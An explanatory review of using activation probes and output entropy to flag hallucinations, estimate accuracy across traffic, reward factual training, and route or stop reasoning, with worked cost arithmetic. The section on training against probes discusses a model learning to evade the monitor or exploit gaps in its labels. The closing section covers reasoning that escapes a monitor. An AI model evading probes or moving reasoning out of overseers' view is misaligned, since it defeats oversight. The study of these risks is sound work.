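For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy beat the linear probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92, so the probe's advantage is clearest on long texts. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. The method misses some errors by design, such as a false statement about how two real people are related.

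With a threshold that flags 10% of the supported items in long factual answers, the adapter version caught 72% of the unsupported ones. False alarms add up in a long answer. If it contains 20 supported items and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

A system that stopped at the first alarm would cut off almost every long answer, so highlighting doubtful phrases makes more sense there.

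Stopping is more practical for short answers. Obeso and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, by replacing the answer with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Monitoring made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They call this trade-off impractical.

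That judgement depends on k. The unmonitored model gives at most 24 right answers and at least 56 wrong ones per 100 questions. At k = 3, giving up 12 right answers is worthwhile if it prevents more than 4 wrong ones, which seems easy to achieve. For a casual user who can easily check an answer, k may be well below 1, and the same trade would look much worse.

### Monitoring accuracy across live traffic

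An operator may also want to know which topics or groups of customers are getting the worst answers. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) estimates the accuracy of each group's answers from output probabilities alone. At each token, it computes the entropy over the 20 most likely next tokens. It summarizes the resulting curve with eleven statistics, including the average, maximum and sum. A trained classifier turns these into a probability that the answer is right, and the average of these probabilities across a group is its estimated accuracy.

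The tests covered nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and used ten mathematics and science benchmarks to stand in for different parts of a system's traffic. The method has not yet been tested on real traffic. With a classifier trained on one easy and one very hard benchmark, the average error on the other eight ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B, with a median of 8. The estimates also ranked the benchmarks by difficulty nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 for every model but one.

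The method's error of 8 points is about what you would expect from checking 25 random answers by hand when the true accuracy is 50%, so it cannot replace checking a few hundred answers on an important topic. But it can cover hundreds of topics continuously and show where checking would be most useful. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also recommend using it this way.

The choice of training data mattered more than the type of classifier. Training on one benchmark gave a median error of 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, and training on four reduced it to between 6 and 16. Mixtures of easy and hard questions worked best, probably because the classifier needs examples of both confident successes and uncertain failures.

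Some of the signal may come from answer length. For GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics, the average surprise per token (the negative log-probability) detected errors with an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, while the sum over all tokens reached 0.91. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so length must contribute much of that result. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, and a solution cut off at the limit is likely to count as wrong. Telling the model to write shorter solutions could therefore change its estimated accuracy without changing its real accuracy.

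Choosing which answers to withhold depends on how well a score ranks them. Monitoring depends mostly on calibration, because averaging over a group of answers cancels random errors but not a shared bias. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro didn't compare their entropy method with a probe on activations, so it is unclear which would give better group estimates. Their method has the advantage of not needing the model's weights.

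### Using a probe as a training reward

Abstention and monitoring leave the model unchanged. A probe's score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce text that scores well. This is attractive for long factual answers, where checking every claim by web search is slow and expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this at Goodfire with Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards*.

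Their system uses four attention probes, trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web for evidence. One finds the factual claims in a text, and another estimates whether each claim is invented. When the second probe raises an alarm, the system asks the model in a separate context to keep, retract or correct the claim, and to write a suitable passage. The other two probes score the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is

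legibility × relevance × probe score

with the original model judging the first two factors. Because the factors multiply, a garbled passage earns almost nothing even if it gets a high probe score. For a passage with factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.6, the reward would be 0.54. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so an adjustable weight pushed the model toward a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

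The main safeguard during training is that the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text written by the model in training. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. The two probes that look for invented claims are not used to compute the reward.

The full system produced 58% fewer invented claims than the original model. This includes generating 32 versions of each correction and choosing among them with the reward probes. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction as follows:

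| Source | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model invents less, without any intervention | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text reduce later inventions | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions themselves | 13 |

Most of the improvement thus depends on running the probes while the model writes. The original model, with the same monitor and inserted corrections but no extra training, achieved a reduction of around 31%. Even in the full system, the monitor caught only 56% of the invented claims. The model corrected 22% of the caught claims, retracted 36% and left 42% unresolved.

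The 10-point gain from training alone doesn't seem to come from making fewer claims. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time, and most benchmark scores changed by a point or less, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check the text with web search.

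### Whether the probe still works afterwards

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable. Critics of such training expect the model to learn to evade the probe instead of learning to be accurate, which would spoil a signal that people could have used for oversight. Prasad and colleagues reply that the frozen copy and the legibility checks make it easier for the model to improve honestly than to evade the probe, but they accept that this could change with more training.

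The evidence after 360 training steps is encouraging. Using the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections gave essentially the same share of successful corrections and retractions with the trained model's activations as with the original model's. On the trained model's activations, 85% to 88% of the monitor's alarms were correct, and it caught 56% to 61% of invented claims.

These checks show that the probes remained useful after training, but the probes could still have become less reliable. Prasad and colleagues don't give the monitor's precision and recall under the same conditions before training, so the checks could have missed a moderate decline. The comparison of activations used a single training run and tested whether the probes still picked good corrections, not whether their probabilities were still calibrated. An operator who relied on the thresholds for abstention and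 review would also need to check calibration.

The frozen copy also prevents only one kind of evasion. A model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy's activations represent as true. The final evaluation would detect this if Gemini labelled the statements as false, but Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels, using the same prompts and search tools. Any kind of error that Gemini consistently fails to flag would receive a high reward during training and then pass the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand, which reduces this risk. A harder test would train the model for much longer and have people who never saw Gemini's labels check the claims that the probes score as safest.

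## Deciding how long the model should reason

Someone pays for every token of a chain of thought, in money and in waiting time. Longer reasoning is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a right answer by enough to justify that price. If a right answer is worth V, the system should reason longer when

V × (chance of a right answer with long reasoning − chance with short reasoning) > price of the extra tokens

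Consider an invented service where half the questions are easy and half are hard.

| Questions | Right with 400 tokens | Right with 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 96% |
| Hard | 45% | 74% |

At $10 per million tokens, the extra 3,600 tokens cost 3.6 cents. On an easy question they raise accuracy by 1 percentage point, so they are worth buying only if a right answer is worth more than $3.60. On a hard question they raise it by 29 points, which lowers the break-even value to about 12 cents.

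A service that always reasons at length answers 85% of questions correctly and uses 4,000 tokens per question. One that sends every easy question to the short mode and every hard one to the long mode answers 84.5% correctly and uses an average of 2,200 tokens, or 45% fewer.

A real router makes mistakes. If it misroutes 20% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 96 = 95.2% on the easy questions and 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 45 = 68.2% on the hard ones, or 81.7% overall. The average is still 2,200 tokens. Sending a random half of the questions to the long mode would give 77.5% for the same number of tokens, so this router achieves only 60% of the accuracy that perfect routing gains over random routing.

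Sending an easy question to the long mode wastes 3,600 tokens, while sending a hard question to the short mode lowers accuracy by 29 points. An operator who cares mostly about accuracy can therefore lower the threshold for long reasoning. With a router that misroutes 40% of the easy questions but only 5% of the hard ones, the model gets 84.0% right with 2,830 tokens.

### Why uncertainty is the wrong target

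A probe for uncertainty would route well in this example, because the questions with low confidence are also the ones that reasoning solves. But suppose there were a third kind of question, about obscure facts the model never learned, which it gets right 10% of the time in either mode. The probe would give these the lowest confidence and send them to the long mode first. Each would use 3,600 extra tokens without improving accuracy.

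*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found something similar with forecasting questions. It had Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer 302 questions without reasoning, measured the entropy over its possible answers, and split the questions into thirds.

| Spread of possible answers | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

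The researchers conclude that reasoning helps only in the middle third, but their figures show the same 4-point gain in the high third. With about 100 questions in each group, that is about four questions, so neither gain is well established. It is clearer that the most uncertain questions stay mostly wrong however long the model reasons. The prompts for these questions also contained the right answer less often (5%, against 16% in the low third), so the model may have needed more evidence rather than more tokens. The researchers suggest looking up further articles for these questions but didn't test this.

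Reasoning can lower accuracy. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks involving the individual characters of a text. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without its reasoning mode and 0.819 with it.

The choice of training label matters just as much for deciding when to stop. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, call a question "lost" if the model would have answered it correctly after full reasoning but gets it wrong after stopping early. They trained the same small classifier with two labels. The first recorded whether the answer so far was right, and the second whether stopping would lose the question. The labels differ when the answer is wrong now and would still be wrong after full reasoning. Stopping then doesn't reduce accuracy, but a classifier trained on the first label learns to continue.

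With a limit of 5% lost questions, the second label saved more tokens than the correctness label for all four models on MMLU-Pro, by 0.7 to 16.3 percentage points. MMLU-Pro has many questions that these models never get right. The correctness label did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and task. The classifier used the model's output, not its activations, but anyone who trains a probe for the same purpose also has to choose between these labels.

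### Routing before the reasoning starts

The forecasting study used its forced answers to build a router, which decides whether the model should reason before answering. One short pass gives the entropy of the possible answers, the probability of the most likely one, its lead over the runner-up and the number of distinct answers. A simple classifier combines these four measures into a score, and the model answers at once if the score passes a fixed cut-off. The router reduced the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47%, and accuracy stayed within about 1 point of full reasoning on every test set.

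This result is weaker than it sounds because reasoning raised the model's accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test set, so a system that never reasoned would have come close to passing the same test. The router did beat both random routing and a version that used the model's stated confidence. According to the researchers, stated confidence did worse because it tracks how hard a question is rather than whether reasoning would change the answer.

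This router uses the probabilities of possible answers, so it isn't a probe. *To Think or Not to Think* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does use activations, but its task is to outline the object in a video that matches a description, such as the instrument that plays the longest. A language model turns the description into a search phrase, and separate vision software then finds the object.

The researchers ran every example three ways: with no reasoning, with one short step, and with a long chain of thought. They scored each result from 0 to 1 and labelled the example with the option that used the least reasoning while scoring within 0.02 of the best. A linear probe then read the last layer's activations at the last input token and predicted whether the example needed any reasoning. It was right 70.1% of the time. On one test set, 42% of the labelled examples needed no reasoning, so always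 predicting that reasoning was needed would have been right about 58% of the time there.

A small neural network on the same activations chose among the three options. It cut the reasoning tokens by 60% and kept about 96% of the quality of always using the long chain. The decision added less than a millisecond. But the network achieved none of the gain available from choosing the labelled option every time, which would have beaten the long chain by 5 to 7 points because long reasoning sometimes added false details to the search phrase.

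These labels take more computation to produce than correctness labels, since each training example needs a run in every mode. They are also noisier. For a hard question from the invented service, if the short and long runs succeed independently, one run of each will show a benefit from reasoning only 41% of the time, no difference 48% of the time, and harm 12% of the time, although the true benefit is 29 percentage points. Several runs per mode would reduce this noise but require still more computation. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a text router trained in a similar way, which turns on reasoning only when the predicted gain passes a threshold.

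In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) avoided this problem by instead predicting which answer the model would give after its chain of thought. Their linear probe read layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt. If the probe was confident enough, the system returned its prediction without generating any text. Otherwise, the model reasoned as usual.

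They chose the threshold with a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to control how often a prediction is wrong. The threshold was the lowest confidence at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on validation questions matched the model's eventual answer. Across 27 classification datasets, the method cut the computation used for inference by 65% on average. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points on any dataset and rose slightly on average, because the questions on which the probe mispredicted the model's answer were often ones the model got wrong anyway.

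The 90% guarantee is about agreement with what the model would have said, not whether the answers are correct, and it assumes that new questions resemble the validation questions. Ashok and May also made no allowance for chance when they picked the threshold, so agreement can fall below 90%. In a related test, where probes predicted whether a reply would follow a required format, agreement fell to 84% on one dataset. When Ashok and May trained and calibrated the probes on datasets other than the one they tested, the saving rose to 81%, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points. Many of the 27 datasets involve identifying the sentiment or topic of a text, which a model can usually do without reasoning, so savings would probably be smaller on mathematics.

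### Predicting the price as well as the benefit

The compute needed for the extra tokens, the other quantity in the rule, also differs between questions. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) sorted each model's answers to a set of programming problems by length. Depending on the model, the answer at the 90th percentile was 11 to 121 times as long as the one at the 10th.

They built a router that chooses among five combinations of model and effort setting. For each question, it picks the option with the highest

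V × predicted chance of success − predicted cost

On average, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, at low effort, solved 51.8% of the programming problems for $0.13 per thousand calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.3% for $0.90, or about 0.2 cents for each additional right answer. The larger gpt-oss-120b, at high effort, solved 89.5% for $3.73, or about $1.40 for each additional right answer. Even $1.40 is a generous estimate, because the 0.2-point gain is less than one of the 341 test problems.

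The predictions come from the activations of a separate small model, Qwen3-4B, which processes the question but does not answer it. For each option, one linear probe predicts success and another predicts the logarithm of the output length. On eight of nine datasets, predicting the length reduced cost by 9% to 33% at equal accuracy, compared with assuming every answer has the option's median length. Perfect knowledge of the lengths would have reduced cost by 29% to 61% on those eight. On the ninth, a set of short programming tasks, perfect knowledge would have reduced cost by only 10%, and the probe produced no measurable savings.

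On most of the mathematics and programming sets, harder problems took longer, so a length estimated from the predicted chance of success worked about as well as a separate length probe. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the length probe saved a further 18%.

The small model's activations can't contain private information about what the other models will do, so the useful information must be mostly about the problem. That fits Srey and colleagues' results with a second model's activations. Customers of closed models can use the method too, since they need only past answers and prices from the large models. Twenty labelled problems were enough to keep most of the saving from the length probe, and models larger than about 2 billion parameters gave no further improvement.

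### Stopping partway through

A router has to decide before any reasoning exists. Early exit decides during the reasoning, when there is more to go on. Boppana and colleagues tested it with the attention probe that predicts which of four options a model will finally choose. As soon as the leading option's probability passes a threshold, the system stops the reasoning and returns that option. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

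| Questions | Threshold | Share of original accuracy kept | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 95% | 97% | 68% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 97% | 50% |

A model with 90% accuracy would fall to 87.3% if it kept 97% of that accuracy. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% and 30%, with "similar accuracy". The researchers also tried a range of thresholds on the test questions, whereas an operator would have to choose one beforehand. They trained the probe only on MMLU questions, so the GPQA result shows that it transfers to harder material in the same format. A similar probe for GPT-OSS 120B became overconfident when they applied it to GPQA.

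The model can still stop too soon when the threshold is high. In the Python question described earlier, the probe's confidence in the wrong answer rose to about 90% before the model corrected itself, so a system with a 90% threshold could have stopped the model at the wrong answer.

Deciding when to stop reasoning is easier with multiple-choice questions. The probe has only four possible outputs, so a single classifier can track the model's choice throughout its reasoning and supply the answer itself. A mathematics problem can have any number as its answer, and a program may run to hundreds of lines. A probe can predict that such an answer has settled, or that it is probably right, but it can't produce it, so the system has to force the model to answer from unfinished reasoning. In tests by Afzal and colleagues, this often failed for Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems.

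In an example from Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-32B settled on its answer to an open-ended question roughly halfway through its reasoning. It had to work out someone's age in ten years, and the right answer was 109. When forced to answer after 0, 128, 256 and 384 tokens, it gave 99, 99, 112 and 119. It gave 109 after 512 tokens, and again after 768 and 1,024. The full reasoning took 1,060 tokens.

*TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a classifier on activations to detect whether the model's eventual answer has already appeared in the reasoning. Labelling the training data doesn't require an answer key. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses linear probes to find the sentence at which the model commits to its answer. It also tests a simpler rule that always stops the reasoning at the average position of that sentence. On every dataset unlike the training data, the simpler rule lost more accuracy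 than the probe, and the gap was largest on competition mathematics.

That comparison is important because any rule that cuts long chains will look good against full reasoning. Dong and colleagues found that, with the same limit of 5% lost questions, giving every question the same token budget saved 20.5% of the tokens on average, almost as much as their trained classifier (22.7%). The classifier saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed budget with two Qwen3 models on mathematics, but 4 to 14 points less on MMLU-Pro. The models got 18% to 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong even after full reasoning, and a fixed budget cuts all the long chains among these without losing any correct answers. Boppana and colleagues compared their early exit only with full reasoning, so it's unclear how much of the 68% a fixed budget would also have saved.

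### Activations against signals from the output

The broadest comparison so far favours stopping rules based on the model's output. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded full chains of thought from five open models on eight benchmarks. They then replayed each chain and noted where each of ten methods would have stopped it. The table covers mathematics and science questions for two of the models.

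| Stopping rule | What it reads | Accuracy, gpt-oss-20b | Efficiency, gpt-oss-20b | Accuracy, R1-Qwen3-8B | Efficiency, R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | – | 0.824 | – | 0.766 | – |
| No reasoning | – | 0.381 | – | 0.269 | – |
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty of the tokens | 0.824 | 0.191 | 0.766 | 0.196 |
| DEER | Confidence in short trial answers | 0.773 | 0.381 | 0.727 | 0.362 |
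| EntroCut | Entropy of the output | 0.773 | 0.380 | 0.714 | 0.382 |
| Answer Convergence | Whether trial answers agree | 0.741 | 0.289 | 0.721 | 0.247 |
| Thought Calibration | Activations | 0.661 | 0.216 | 0.553 | 0.189 |
| TERMINATOR | Activations | 0.450 | 0.089 | 0.286 | 0.017 |

The efficiency score compares a stopping rule with a hindsight rule, which uses the answer key to stop each chain at the shortest of 12 lengths that gives a right answer. For each of many accuracy levels, it divides the number of tokens the hindsight rule needs to reach that level by the number the real rule needs. The score is the average of these ratios, counting any level the real rule never reaches as zero. A perfect score is 1.

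Both rules based on activations lost a lot of accuracy, and TERMINATOR did little better than no reasoning at all. This is weak evidence against using activations in general, because Nguyen and colleagues had to retrain the two rules, using only mathematics problems, while most of the output-based rules needed no training. Also, neither rule used an attention probe like the one in Boppana and colleagues' experiment. The audit does show that a learned stopping rule can fail badly on new models and new kinds of question, which agrees with how correctness probes behave.

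No method was best in every case, and all of them performed poorly outside mathematics and science. On programming problems, the best efficiency score was below 0.15 for four of the five models. One reason is that a trial answer to a programming problem tends to begin with imports and declarations, which give little evidence of whether the solution works. On questions that test for common misconceptions and invented facts, early stopping was sometimes worse than no reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B was 52.4% accurate without reasoning and 56.9% with full reasoning, but only 46.5% when DEER stopped it early.

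The hindsight rule makes the remaining room for improvement look larger than it is. It counts a question as a success if the model's answer is right at any of up to 12 reasoning lengths. A model that guessed at random on yes-no questions would almost always be right at one of 12 lengths, but no real rule could tell which. Some of the changes in answers between lengths are real, however. When the researchers sampled eight answers at each of many random stopping points, right answers turned into wrong ones slightly more often than random variation would explain, by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

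### Running it in a service

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let developers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and the open Qwen3 models accept a limit on the number of reasoning tokens. Developers don't need access to activations to use these controls. Nguyen and colleagues' survey lists several research systems that read activations, but no commercial service that uses one to set reasoning effort. The cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini don't set it either. The three companies could use a probe for this purpose, but none of the studies above reports that they do.

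To use a probe, a provider that runs its own model has to make its serving software output the activations from the chosen layer. This is a small amount of data if the probe reads one token, but an attention probe that runs throughout the reasoning needs activations for every token. Customers of a closed model can't read its activations, but they can use a fixed budget or a separate small model. They can also use forced answers if the interface lets them write the beginning of the reply.

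Forcing trial answers, unlike reading a probe, can be expensive if the server doesn't keep its work on the earlier text. The customer then pays to send the reasoning so far twice at each check, once for the trial answer and once to resume. Checks after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens add up to 20,000 input tokens. If input costs a quarter as much as output, the checks cost as much as 5,000 output tokens, which is more than the 4,000 tokens of reasoning generated by the last check.

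With stored work, saving tokens also saves time. Dong and colleagues served Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor with 16 requests running at once. On competition mathematics, their classifier cut the average response time to 80% of that for full reasoning, and the fixed budget cut it to 93%. On MMLU-Pro, the classifier cut it to 65% and the fixed budget to 60%.

Updating the model changes its activations, so a probe trained on the old version needs testing, and probably retraining, on the new one. Changing the questions can be just as harmful. When Dong and colleagues set a stopping rule on one benchmark and used it on another, the rule lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 cases. Choosing the thresholds again on the new benchmark fixed the problem every time.

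Choosing a threshold that keeps the loss within a limit requires labelled questions, and a strict limit requires many. Dong and colleagues accept a rule only if a statistical test makes it unlikely that its true loss exceeds the limit. For a limit of 5% and a 5% chance of error, a rule may lose at most one of 99 questions, or 16 of 500. Small calibration sets therefore force the operator to choose cautious thresholds that save few tokens. Where their classifier beat the fixed budget, it took about 2,200 to 5,200 requests to save as many tokens as were spent on its training data. This excludes the cost of finding the correct answers, which could easily exceed the cost of those tokens.

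**Logging.** When a system stops a chain of thought early, the operator can't see what answer it would have reached. To measure the loss, the operator has to let a random sample of questions run to the end and compare the answer at the stopping point with the final one. With 500 such questions and a true loss of 5%, the estimate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Without an answer key, the comparison shows how often the answer changed but not whether it improved. Each record should include the probe's score, the threshold, the model and probe versions, and the number of tokens used, because otherwise a later drop in accuracy will be hard to trace.

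### What an overseer loses

People and other models can also check written reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues asked a language model to rate, from 10 to 100, how well the reasoning that remained after an early stop supported the final answer. They tested only four of the stopping rules, on four models and four benchmarks. Even among correct answers, the shortened reasoning scored lower than full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. The drop was mostly 5 to 13 points on MMLU-Pro and 10 to 32 points on TruthfulQA, excluding TERMINATOR, whose drops were sometimes far larger.

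Some of the lost text may have been padding, written after the model had settled on its answer. Rating the visible text can't separate this padding from reasoning the model needed. But a model may also contradict itself, notice a mistake or mention a doubt late in a chain, and a reviewer can't follow up on these signs if the model stops before writing them. Ashok and May's system goes furthest, returning an answer with no reasoning whenever the probe is confident.

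A model may also keep reasoning in its answer after its reasoning section is cut off. When Qwen3.5-4B was stopped very early, nearly half of its answers contained signs of continued reasoning, such as "wait" or "actually". A monitor that reads only the reasoning section would miss that text. Operators need a random sample of full reasoning chains to measure accuracy, and reviewers can use the same sample. For decisions with serious consequences, it makes sense to let the model finish reasoning every time.
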